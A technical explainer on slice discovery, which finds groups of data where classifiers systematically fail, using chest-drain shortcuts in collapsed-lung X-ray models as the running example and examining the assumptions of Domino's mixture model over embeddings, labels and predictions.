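# Slice discovery with mixture models: finding groups of data on which a classifier systematically errs

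## What is slice discovery and why is average accuracy not enough?

Slice discovery is the search for groups of data on which a trained classifier does badly, when nobody has marked those groups in advance. The usual example comes from chest X-rays. Several hospitals have released large collections of labelled X-rays, which researchers use to train neural networks to detect conditions such as pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the trapped air escape. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, and most patients with a collapsed lung in such a collection already have one, so a network can score well by detecting the tube. It then tends to miss the patients without one, whose collapsed lungs can be fatal if left untreated.

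Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They took an existing network for a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. The radiologist repeatedly found collapsed lungs without drains among the cases it had missed, then labelled the test images for drains so that the two groups could be scored separately. The score was the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients who were already being treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues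 used the term *hidden stratification* for the problem that one class label covers several kinds of case that differ in ways that matter, and the dataset does not record which kind each case is.

Newer networks still have the problem, though its size varies a good deal. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. With only one new layer trained on top, one of them, MedImageInsight, caught 96.7% of small collapsed lungs in patients with a drain, but all eight did no better than guessing in patients without one. Retraining the whole network raised MedImageInsight to 72.0% on the cases without a drain. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that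 learn from images paired with text, and five did worse on patients without drains.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap. They trained a simple classifier on the features of one of those six models and got an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But a program produced some of the drain labels, and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain but were labeled as having none, so the true gap is uncertain.

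### What an average hides

In an invented test set of 10,000 X-rays, 2,000 show a collapsed lung, and 400 of those come from patients without a drain. A classifier is right on only 160 of these 400 X-rays (40%), compared with 9,340 of the other 9,600 (97.3%). Its overall accuracy is still 95%. The 400 X-rays are 4% of the data but account for 240 of the 500 errors, nearly half. Even if the classifier got all 400 wrong, its overall accuracy would fall only to 93.4%.

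A *confusion matrix* counts the examples by true label and predicted label:

| | Predicted: collapsed | Predicted: not collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly collapsed** | 1,700 | 300 |
| **Truly not collapsed** | 200 | 7,800 |

The 300 are false negatives and the 200 are false positives. This breakdown is more useful than the average because it shows that the classifier misses 15% of collapsed lungs. But the matrix doesn't record whether a patient had a drain, so it can't show that 240 of the 300 misses come from undrained patients, or that the classifier missed only 60 of the 1,600 drained ones.

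A *slice* is a group of examples that share an attribute, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Knowing which slices a classifier does badly on changes how people use it. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients and so should probably not be used in a children's hospital.

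A useful slice needs two properties. *Underperformance* means that the classifier's accuracy on the slice is lower than on the rest of the data by more than a chosen margin. *Coherence* means that the members share one concept that a person can understand. Either is easy to get without the other. A slice made of all 500 errors in the invented test set has zero accuracy, but it mixes missed collapsed lungs, both drained and undrained, with 200 false alarms. A doctor would learn from it only that the classifier makes mistakes, and a random fifty of those errors would be no better. Any recorded attribute gives a coherent slice, but the classifier may do no worse on it. For example, "X-rays of women" is a clear group, but Pedersen and colleagues saw no notable difference between the sexes in how well their classifier detected collapsed lungs in the NIH data.

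### The problem in formal terms

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) formalized slice discovery in *Domino*, which is also the name of their method. The inputs are a trained classifier *h* and a labelled dataset. In practice, the classifier must not have seen this dataset in training. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that deep networks fit their training data so closely that the few mistakes left there carry little information about mistakes on new data. The output is a set of slicing functions. Each one takes an example and its true label, and returns 1 if the example belongs to the candidate slice and 0 otherwise.

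Write *X* for the input, *Y* for the true label, and *S* = 1 if an example belongs to a given slice. Let ℓ be a score that is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, so that its average is the accuracy. The classifier underperforms on the slice if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=0]-\varepsilon$$

where ε is the margin. Its size depends on the application, and Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 percentage points in their experiments. The undrained lungs pass easily, since 40% is far below 97.3% minus 10. Yu and colleagues compare the slice with the whole population instead of with the rest of the data. For a slice of 4% that hardly matters (the gap is 55 points instead of 57.3), but for a slice that holds half the data it cuts the gap in half.

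The formal problem assumes that there are some true slices, *S*⁽¹⁾ to *S*⁽ᵏ⁾, on each of which the classifier underperforms. A method succeeds if, for every true slice *u*, at least one of its slicing functions ψ⁽ᵛ⁾ satisfies

$$P\left(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\right) > \beta$$

This means that more than a share β of the examples the function picks out belong to the true slice. The test is fairly lenient. A function that picks out only 20 of the 400 undrained lungs can pass, because the condition concerns the purity of the candidate slice and not how much of the true slice it covers. There is also no penalty for a method that returns a dozen worthless groups along with the good one. The test requires knowing the true slices, so researchers can use it to compare methods on prepared data, but a hospital cannot use it to check whether a method has found everything wrong with its own classifier.

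### Why classifiers fail on particular slices

Drawing on Oakden-Rayner and colleagues and on a survey of published cases, Eyuboglu and colleagues identify three common causes.

If a subclass is rare in the training data, errors on it barely change the loss that training tries to minimise, and the network may never learn to handle it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a network for detecting hip fractures that had reached an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of the total. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cite skin-lesion classifiers that do noticeably worse on darker skin, which is scarce in their training data. Rarity alone does not determine how well a network does on a subclass, though. Another type of hip fracture was rarer still, at 5% of the total, and the network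 found 95.7% of those.

The errors in the chest-drain case come from a misleading correlation. If collapsed lungs and drains usually occur together, a network may learn to rely on the drain. It will then miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains and raise false alarms for patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. Melanoma detection has a similar problem. Dermatologists mark suspicious lesions with violet ink, and the survey by Eyuboglu and colleagues includes classifiers that came to rely on the ink.

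Labels may be less accurate in one slice than elsewhere. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined MURA, a collection of X-rays of limbs and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's review found that 92% of the fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were. A network trained on these labels scored an AUC of 0.76 on degenerative disease, against 0.91 overall. The signs of the disease are also subtle, so bad labels probably don't explain the whole gap. If a slice discovery method searches data with the same faulty labels, some of the "errors" it finds will be correct predictions on mislabelled images.

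The cause of a real slice is not always known. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that mammography classifiers missed abnormalities more often when they appeared as architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue. The difference remained after adjusting for breast density, race and age.

### Tables have columns, images do not

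When the data come as a table, a condition on the columns defines a slice, and a program can search through the conditions. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a system that does this. The paper's running example is a classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The measure of error is log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for a classifier that always gives both outcomes a 50% probability. The loss was 0.35 overall, 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates. Slice Finder starts with simple conditions and moves to more complicated ones, keeping those where the loss is higher than on the rest of the data by a margin that is both large and statistically significant. It also has to correct for the number of conditions it tries,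 because with the usual 5% threshold, eight tests give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made the search exact. The number of possible conditions grows exponentially, but adding a condition can only make a slice smaller, so the program can discard a whole branch of the search once a slice falls below a minimum size. It ranks slices by

$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{\text{error rate in slice}}{\text{overall error rate}}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{\text{size of dataset}}{\text{size of slice}}-1\right)$$

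and reports only those with a positive score. The weight α decides how much errors count against size. In the invented test set, the error rate on undrained lungs is 12 times the average and the dataset is 25 times the size of the slice. With the default α of 0.5 the score is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 24 = −6.5, so SliceLine would not report the slice at all, even in a table with a column for drains. The user would have to raise α above about 0.69. Work on tables continues: Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, search exhaustively for conditions under which the AUC is low, and then test the findings on a separate part of the data.

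Images, audio and text often have no columns to search. *VISLIX* (2025) notes that researchers have used metadata to apply the table methods to images, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes slicing by recorded attributes as the standard approach in medicine. That works for age or sex, but not for drains in the NIH collection, which has no labels for them. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes using a second network just to detect drains, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does much the same for CheXpert, another large collection. But people only build a drain detector if they already suspect that drains affect the classifier. Text has the same problem, and according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), researchers responded by finding slices in a network's learned representations instead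 of metadata.

Such a representation is an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that a neural network computes for an input so that similar inputs lie close together. In a good embedding, X-rays with drains lie closer to each other than to X-rays without drains, even though no label mentions drains. A group of similar images then forms a region in space, and a program can search for regions with many errors. This works only if the embedding captures the relevant difference. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training pushes networks to ignore variation irrelevant to their task, so the classifier's own embedding may contain little information about the cause of an error.

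A *mixture model* is one way to find groups in such a space. It assumes that each example came from one of several hidden groups, or components, each with its own typical location and spread. The fitting procedure estimates the locations, the spreads and each example's membership by searching for values that make the observed data probable. The model assigns membership as probabilities, so an X-ray between two components might belong to one with a probability of 70% and to the other with 30%. Domino fits a mixture to the embedding, the true label and the predicted label together, so some components tend to collect X-rays that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. Other components hold mostly correct predictions and are of no interest as slices.

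## Why not simply cluster the data or search for high loss?

A developer can try several simpler methods before fitting a joint mixture model. The simplest is to sort the examples by loss and look at the worst ones. The usual loss is cross-entropy (the log loss in the census example), which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label. A confident mistake therefore has a high loss.

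d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, made such lists for several trained networks. For a network that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative, the list consisted almost entirely of mislabelled reviews, such as one that called a CD a waste of money but came with a rating of four or five stars. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the list had little structure. Yu and colleagues had the same trouble with street scenes: the high-loss images showed hardly any common pattern, while a more careful search turned up a group of images all taken at night.

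Sorting images by loss sometimes works. In a small collection of X-rays labelled for pneumonia, the high-loss list was enough to spot two problem groups, images with very high contrast and images with a letter R at the side. But a list of errors can make a problem look worse than it is. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. If a search returns only the other 10%, the user may conclude that the classifier fails on all such images.

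### Reading the confusion matrix

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Domino with other methods, including the confusion matrix, treating each cell as a candidate slice. In the invented test set, the false-negative cell holds 300 X-rays, 240 of them from patients without a drain. Ten X-rays drawn at random from that cell would include about eight from such patients, which is a good result for a method that doesn't use the images.

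When a classifier relies on a misleading correlation, like the one with drains, it errs mostly on the examples that break the correlation, so the slice nearly coincides with the error cells of the confusion matrix. In some tests on such slices, the confusion matrix did better than Domino's mixture model. Eyuboglu and colleagues concluded that inspecting the matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong.

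Inspecting a cell of the confusion matrix works much less well when the cell mixes several causes. If a rare type of collapsed lung accounted for 30 of the 300 misses, a random sample of ten would include about one. A two-class classifier has only two error cells, however many causes its errors have. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 error cells, far more than the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so most cells are empty. Even when most of the 300 missed lungs share a feature, a doctor still has to look through them to notice it.

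### Clustering within each class

The opposite approach is to group similar inputs first and check the errors afterwards. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called GEORGE. GEORGE takes the trained classifier's embedding, the activations of its last hidden layer, and usually reduces it to one or two dimensions with UMAP, a technique designed to keep near neighbours close together. It then clusters each class separately, so collapsed lungs never share a cluster with healthy ones.

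GEORGE clusters the data by fitting a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to positions only. It tries two to ten clusters per class and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Standard clustering often missed small groups, and the classifier frequently did badly on these. GEORGE therefore splits each cluster into five and keeps the pieces that are large enough and have a better silhouette score than before. Sohoni and colleagues then retrained the classifier using these clusters.

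Clustering can find groups that nobody has labelled. In a collection of skin photographs, 48% of the benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch beside them, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with a patch from those without. In 70% of runs, it also found a cluster of images without patches in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier did worse on the images without patches, and worse still on the biopsied lesions.

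But GEORGE also often divided the images with patches by patch colour, which produced coherent clusters that are no use for finding errors. The clustering doesn't favour groups on which the classifier fails, so it can split a high-error region across several clusters. d'Eon and colleagues tested this by fitting plain Gaussian mixtures with 20 or 50 clusters to four datasets. On three of them, a direct search for high loss found a region with a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, two clusters had a higher loss than the region found by the search but contained fewer examples.

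Clusters aren't always coherent either. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the images in each of GEORGE's worst clusters shared a label but little else. Clustering each class separately rules out any slice that spans classes, and it needs enough examples in each class. GEORGE's clustering failed on ImageNet, where the validation set has only 50 images per class.

Sohoni and colleagues also tried using the errors. The classifier's output is a fixed function of its last layer, so if two subclasses had the same distribution there, the classifier would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the subclasses differ at least along the direction that crosses the decision boundary. For two of their four datasets, they clustered on that direction alone. They admit that this comes close to picking out the examples the network got wrong or nearly wrong. In one of these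 datasets, a test with birds on unusual backgrounds, a cluster held over 90% of the water birds photographed on land, but those birds might make up only a fifth of the cluster.

### Adding the loss as one more coordinate

Eyuboglu and colleagues tried combining the two approaches by appending each example's loss to its embedding and clustering the longer vectors. This often failed to find underperforming slices, and they think the likely reason is that the other coordinates outweigh the loss.

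A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Take an embedding with 128 coordinates, and suppose that they vary independently and that each has a variance of 1. For two random examples, each coordinate adds 2 on average to the squared distance between them, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-z'\rVert^2 = 128\times 2 = 256,$$

with a standard deviation of 32. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the extra coordinate be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, instead of the exact loss. With the 5% error rate of the invented test set, its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. After rescaling to a variance of 1, an error and a correct prediction differ by 1/0.0475 ≈ 21 in squared distance. That is less than the ordinary variation of 32 between pairs of images. Averaged over all pairs, the new coordinate supplies 2 out of 258, or less than 1% of the squared distance, and an algorithm that groups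 by distance will hardly respond to it. In real embeddings some directions vary much more than others, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller and the problem somewhat milder.

Multiplying the extra coordinate by a constant helps only up to a point. A factor of about 11.3 (the square root of 128) would make it count as much, on average, as all the others together. But an error and a correct prediction would then be about 2,700 apart, ten times the typical distance between images, so the clusters would mostly separate errors from correct predictions and depend little on image content.

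Another option is to shrink the embedding first, as Plumb and colleagues did in PlaneSpot. It reduces each image to two coordinates and appends the classifier's confidence in the true class, multiplied by an adjustable weight. If all three coordinates had equal variance, the confidence coordinate would account for a third of the average squared distance. Whether this works seems to depend on the details, since Sohoni and colleagues got worse results when they combined their UMAP coordinates with the direction across the decision boundary.

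### Fitting a function to the errors

The next method predicts the errors from the embedding. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, designed it to correct a classifier that they could query but not retrain. Let *f*(*x*) be the predicted probability of the positive class and *y* the true label, 0 or 1. The residual *f*(*x*) − *y* is −0.9 for a collapsed lung to which the classifier gave a 10% probability, and +0.9 for a healthy one to which it gave 90%. An auditor, which is itself a small learning algorithm, fits a function *h* to the residuals. If *h* still correlates with the residuals on other data, the errors follow a pattern, and the method corrects the predictions by

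$$f_{t+1}(x)\;\propto\; e^{-\eta h(x)}\,f_t(x)$$

where η is the step size. It then fits a new auditor to what is left, and stops when the correlation falls below a chosen threshold.

For images, the auditor was a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Kim and colleagues fitted it to the derivative of the loss, which grows with the size of the residual. In a test on a network that classified faces by gender, the three highest-scoring images in the first round were all of women, including both black women and white women. After one correction, the top images were all of dark-skinned women, although the auditor had no labels for race or skin colour.

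In the version that Eyuboglu and colleagues tested, the examples that score highest on each round's function form a candidate slice. Its main limitation is that a linear function can only rise or fall steadily in one direction. Suppose three equally large groups lie in a row at positions −1, 0 and 1, with error rates of 2%, 40% and 2%. The best straight line through these rates is flat, so the regression misses the bad group in the middle. In 128 dimensions, a bad group is less likely to have other groups on every side, but the highest-scoring examples are still the most extreme in some direction and may not be typical of any group.

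Successive rounds can also return nearly the same slice. The code in Domino's software library uses a step size of 0.1 and five rounds by default. With that step size, a score of 2 raises a predicted probability of 20% only to about 23%, so the next regression fits almost the same errors.

### Moving a spotlight over the embedding space

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, came closest to what Domino's designers wanted, and they name it as their inspiration. It searches for one compact region of the embedding space with a high average loss. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ, which is larger for a narrower region. Each example has an embedding *zᵢ*, a loss ℓᵢ and a weight *kᵢ* that is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. Spotlight chooses the centre and precision that solve

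$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i \ge S, \qquad k_i = e^{-\tau\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2/2}$$

The first expression is the average loss, weighted by a spherical Gaussian, which is equally wide in every direction. This weighting follows the Spotlight code that Domino's library copies. The Spotlight paper gives a different curve, which also falls from 1 at the centre.

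Without the size constraint, the best spotlight would shrink onto the single example with the highest loss, which may well be a labelling error. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. Small spotlights selected too few examples to reveal a common theme, and large ones included too many. They chose 2% for images and 5% for other data, and Eyuboglu and colleagues used 2% in their tests. At 2%, the weights in a set of 10,000 X-rays must add up to at least 200.

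The search starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset and improves it in small steps. A penalty for being too small takes the place of the strict constraint, and it loosens gradually so that the spotlight can contract. To find another region, the method reduces the losses that the first one covered,

$$\ell_i' = \left(1-\frac{k_i}{\max_j k_j}\right)\ell_i$$

and runs again. An example with the largest weight drops to a loss of zero, while one with half that weight keeps half its loss.

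The results were often easy to interpret. On FairFace, the first three spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden. On the Amazon reviews, the first found reviews in Spanish, which the network, trained only on English, consistently classified as negative. But the minimum size causes trouble with small slices. If only 50 of the 10,000 X-rays belong to a slice, they can supply at most a quarter of the required weight, and the rest must come from their neighbours.

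### What the loss leaves out

Spotlight's other weakness is that it does not distinguish a false negative from a false positive with the same loss, because its objective contains only the losses and the positions. For example, a classifier produces a false negative if it gives a collapsed lung a 10% probability of being collapsed, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. It produces a false positive if it gives a healthy lung a 90% probability of being collapsed, and the cross-entropy is −ln(1 − 0.9), which is also 2.3.

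This matters when both kinds of error occur among similar images. Suppose a spotlight finds a group of bedside X-rays with 30 false negatives and 30 false positives. The classifier may miss collapsed lungs because the air shows up only faintly when a patient is lying down, and raise false alarms because a fold of skin can look like the edge of a lung. A developer who sees one group of 60 errors may look for a single cause, when there are two that need different training examples to fix.

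Kim and colleagues had already noted that a classifier may make false positive and false negative predictions "for very different reasons". Their method therefore fits its auditor separately to the predicted positives, the predicted negatives and all the data. The Spotlight code has optional penalties for regions with mixed labels or mixed predictions, but they are off by default. More recently, Konforti and colleagues rank slices partly by how much their members agree on the wrong prediction. Their measure of agreement is 1 if all the errors have the same predicted class, and would be 0 for the 60 bedside errors.

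One can also keep using the loss but search each true class separately. With two classes, this determines the type of error, because every mistake on a collapsed lung is a false negative. Yu and colleagues do this in several of their case studies. Their method looks for high-loss examples that are near neighbours in the embedding space. It has since scored better than Domino on a benchmark that Domino's designers built, so a search based on loss can work well.

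Splitting the data by class works less well when there are many classes. The true label no longer determines which wrong class the classifier predicted, each class may have few examples, and groups that span classes cannot be found. On ImageNet, Spotlight found such groups, including one of assorted tools and one of dogs, where the network recognised the general kind of object but confused the classes within it. To separate different types of error and still allow a group to span classes, a method has to model the similarity of the inputs together with the true and predicted labels.

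## What does a mixture model over embeddings, labels and predictions assume?

Domino does this with a *generative model*, an imagined account of how each record in the dataset arose from a series of random draws. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume four draws for each example:

1. Draw a component from a categorical distribution. This works like a loaded die with one face per component, 25 by default.
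2. Draw the embedding from that component's Gaussian.
3. Draw the true label from the component's label probabilities.
4. Draw the predicted label from the component's prediction probabilities.

This account is useful because a program can work backwards from the records to the components, even though X-rays don't really come about this way. A real classifier computes its prediction from the image, while the fourth draw depends only on the component, not on the image or the true label. In the invented test set, one component could cover the 400 collapsed lungs without drains. Its Gaussian would cover the region where the embeddings of those X-rays lie, and it would give the label "collapsed" a probability of 100% and the prediction "collapsed" a probability of 40%.

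### The likelihood and its parameters

The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset:

$$\ell(\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;p_j(y_i)\;\hat p_j(\hat y_i)$$

There are *n* examples and *K* components. The weight *wⱼ* is the share of the data from component *j*, and the weights add up to 1. The second factor is the density of a Gaussian with mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ at the embedding *zᵢ*. The last two factors are the probabilities that component *j* gives to the example's true label *yᵢ* and to its predicted label *ŷᵢ*. The symbol φ stands for all the parameters. The inner sum runs over the components, any of which could have produced the example, and the outer sum runs over the examples. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Domino's full formula also raises the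 label and prediction factors to a power, gamma, which equals 1 in this version.

By default, the covariance is diagonal. Each component has a separate variance for each coordinate, but the coordinates don't vary together within it, so the Gaussian density is a product of one-dimensional bell curves:

$$\mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)=\prod_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_{jd}^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z_d-\mu_{jd})^2}{2\sigma_{jd}^2}\right)$$

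With 25 components, *D* = 128 dimensions and two classes, the model has 6,474 free parameters:

| Parameters | Number |
|---|---|
| Means (25 × 128) | 3,200 |
| Variances (25 × 128) | 3,200 |
| Component weights | 24 |
| Label probabilities | 25 |
| Prediction probabilities | 25 |
| **Total** | **6,474** |

The last weight follows from the other 24, and with two classes the probability of one class determines the other. Domino's code has the same parameter count. About 99% of the parameters describe the embedding. A full covariance matrix, which lets every pair of coordinates vary together, would need 8,256 numbers per component and bring the total to 209,674. In a set of 10,000 X-rays, the average component has only 400 examples for estimating its parameters.

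Many classifiers output a probability instead of a single label. For these, Domino uses a shortcut that its documentation describes as naive. It averages the component's prediction probabilities, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives an X-ray a 70% chance of showing a collapsed lung and the component's probability for that prediction is 90%, the last factor is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the classifier gives a 50% chance, the factor is 0.5 for every component, so the prediction does not affect which component the X-ray joins.

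### Independence within a component

Multiplying the factors amounts to assuming that the embedding, the true label and the predicted label are independent within a component. Once the component is known, the true label gives no further information about the prediction. Each component therefore implies a full confusion matrix, in which every cell is a product, and an error rate:

$$P(y,\hat y\mid j)=p_j(y)\,\hat p_j(\hat y),\qquad \text{error}_j=1-\sum_{c}p_j(c)\,\hat p_j(c)$$

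For the undrained lungs this works perfectly. The implied error rate is 1 − (1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6) = 60%, which is the true rate. It works badly for a group that mixes the classes. Suppose one component had to cover the whole invented test set. Of the 10,000 X-rays, 20% have the label "collapsed" and 19% have that prediction, and multiplying these shares gives the following counts:

| | Actual | Implied by a single component |
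|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,700 | 380 |
| False negatives | 300 | 1,620 |
| False positives | 200 | 1,520 |
| True negatives | 7,800 | 6,480 |

The implied error rate is 31.4%, but the real one is 5%. Labels and predictions are correlated because the classifier is usually right, and a single component cannot represent that correlation.

In the most extreme case, one component has 50 true positives and 50 true negatives, and another has 50 false positives and 50 false negatives. In both, half of the labels and half of the predictions are "collapsed", so the model estimates an error rate of 50% for each, although the classifier is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second.

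Splitting either group improves the fit. In the mixed component, the label and the prediction each have probability 1/2, which contributes a factor of 1/4 to each example's likelihood. After a split into two pure components, both probabilities are 1, but each new component has half the weight of the old one, so the factor is 1/2. If the embeddings of the two halves do not differ, each example's likelihood doubles, and its log-likelihood rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the embeddings differ, the gain is larger.

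Other mixtures gain nothing from a split:

| Component of 50 + 50 | Labelled collapsed | Predicted collapsed | Implied error | Actual error | Gain per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives, true negatives | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| False positives, false negatives | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.69 |
| True positives, false negatives | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| True positives, false positives | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

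In general, the gain available without using the embeddings is the mutual information between label and prediction within the component, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero whenever all members share a label or all share a prediction.

The independence assumption therefore separates false positives from false negatives, and the errors in a fitted component tend to be of one type. It does not separate errors from correct predictions. For the whole test set, the largest possible gain is 0.31 nats per example, and two components are enough to reach it: one for the truly collapsed lungs, with a 15% error rate, and one for the rest, with 2.5%. The model can isolate the undrained lungs only if their embeddings differ. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started the fitting from clusters of embeddings alone, they got components that mixed false positives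 with true positives. A gamma above 1 favors splitting these as well.

Some mixing of correct and incorrect predictions within a component is useful. The classifier got 160 of the undrained lungs right, and keeping them in the component gives the slice's true error rate. Without them, the classifier would appear to get every case in the slice wrong.

Leaving false positives and false negatives in one component is more harmful, because Domino chooses which components to report by ranking them on the difference between their label probabilities and their prediction probabilities. If the fitting fails to split the earlier group of 60 bedside errors, 30 in each direction, both probabilities are 50% and the difference is zero. The group then comes last in the ranking even though every prediction in it is wrong.

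A model could avoid the false confusion matrix by giving each component a separate probability for every cell. With two classes, that takes three numbers per component instead of two. But a component could then mix false positives and false negatives without fitting the data any worse, so the fit would not favor separating them. The model sorts errors by type because it assumes that label and prediction are independent within a component, even though this is false for most mixed groups.

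Domino relies on this effect to get extra classes, but elsewhere in statistics it is a nuisance. Latent class analysis sorts people into hidden classes by their answers to questions, and usually assumes the answers are independent within a class. Lee, Jung and Park (2020), in *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis*, warn that if the answers are still correlated within a class, the analysis tends to produce spurious extra classes.

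Medicine has a closer parallel in models that estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests when nobody knows for certain who has the disease. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests often work in similar ways, for instance by measuring the same biomarker, and that ignoring the resulting dependence can bias the accuracy estimates. A radiologist's label and a classifier's prediction for the same X-ray are much like two such tests. Counting the actual errors among a component's members is therefore safer than trusting the error rate that its probabilities imply.

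The model also assumes that the embedding is independent of the label and prediction within a component, so the error rate must be the same throughout the component. Suppose a classifier misses none of the largest collapsed lungs and 60% of the smallest, the miss rate rises steadily as size decreases, and every size is equally common. A single component would assign all of them a miss rate of 30%. Two components would assign 15% to the larger half and 45% to the smaller half, and a user might mistake the boundary between them for a real division in the data.

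### Gaussian shape

A Gaussian component is an ellipsoidal cloud that is densest at its centre. For ordinary photographs, Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network that places images and captions in the same space. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined these embeddings for 5,000 captioned photographs. The photographs lay in a thin shell around their mean, at an average distance of 7.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and none were near the mean. This shell doesn't count against Domino's assumption that components are Gaussian, because points drawn from a Gaussian in many dimensions also lie in a thin shell. If the Gaussian has 512 independent coordinates of equal variance, almost all points lie within 10% of the same distance from the centre.

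Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, argue for von Mises–Fisher distributions instead of Gaussians. These are roughly bell curves on the surface of a sphere. CLIP compares embeddings by the angle between them, so they rescale each embedding to length 1 and fit a mixture of these distributions. They tested the fitted model on recognising images unlike those it was fitted to. At a setting that accepts 95% of the familiar images, it wrongly accepted 48% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 68% for an earlier method that used a single Gaussian for all the data. This is good evidence for using many components, but little evidence about whether those components should be Gaussian. The two distributions are also closely related, since on a sphere a Gaussian that is equally wide in every direction has the same form as a von Mises–Fisher distribution.

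Work on the slices themselves provides better evidence against compact clouds. Yu and colleagues, who search for high-loss examples that are near neighbours, divided a collection of celebrity photographs by hair colour, by sex and then by both. The variance of the embeddings did not always fall when a group became more specific, for example from men to blond men, although it should if groups are compact clouds. The number of near neighbours that members had within their group rose every time. A coherent slice can apparently be long or curved, with each member close to a few others but far from most.

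If a slice lies along a curve in the embedding space, a Gaussian mixture can either cover it with several components or stretch one component over the whole curve. With several components, the user sees several slices with the same theme and may mistake each for a separate, smaller problem. A single stretched component also takes in unrelated examples from the space between the curve's ends. These examples make the common theme harder to see, and they lower the slice's error rate if the classifier handles them well.

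### Diagonal covariance

Levi and Gilboa also found that some coordinates of CLIP embeddings vary far more than others. This favours Domino's separate variances over the single variance that Spotlight uses. But they found strong correlations between coordinates, which a diagonal covariance can't represent.

Domino partly avoids the problem of correlated coordinates when it reduces long embeddings to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis, which rotates the space so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated across the whole dataset. They can still be correlated within a mixture component. For example, two coordinates may be positively correlated in one group and negatively correlated in another, and the two correlations may cancel across the dataset.

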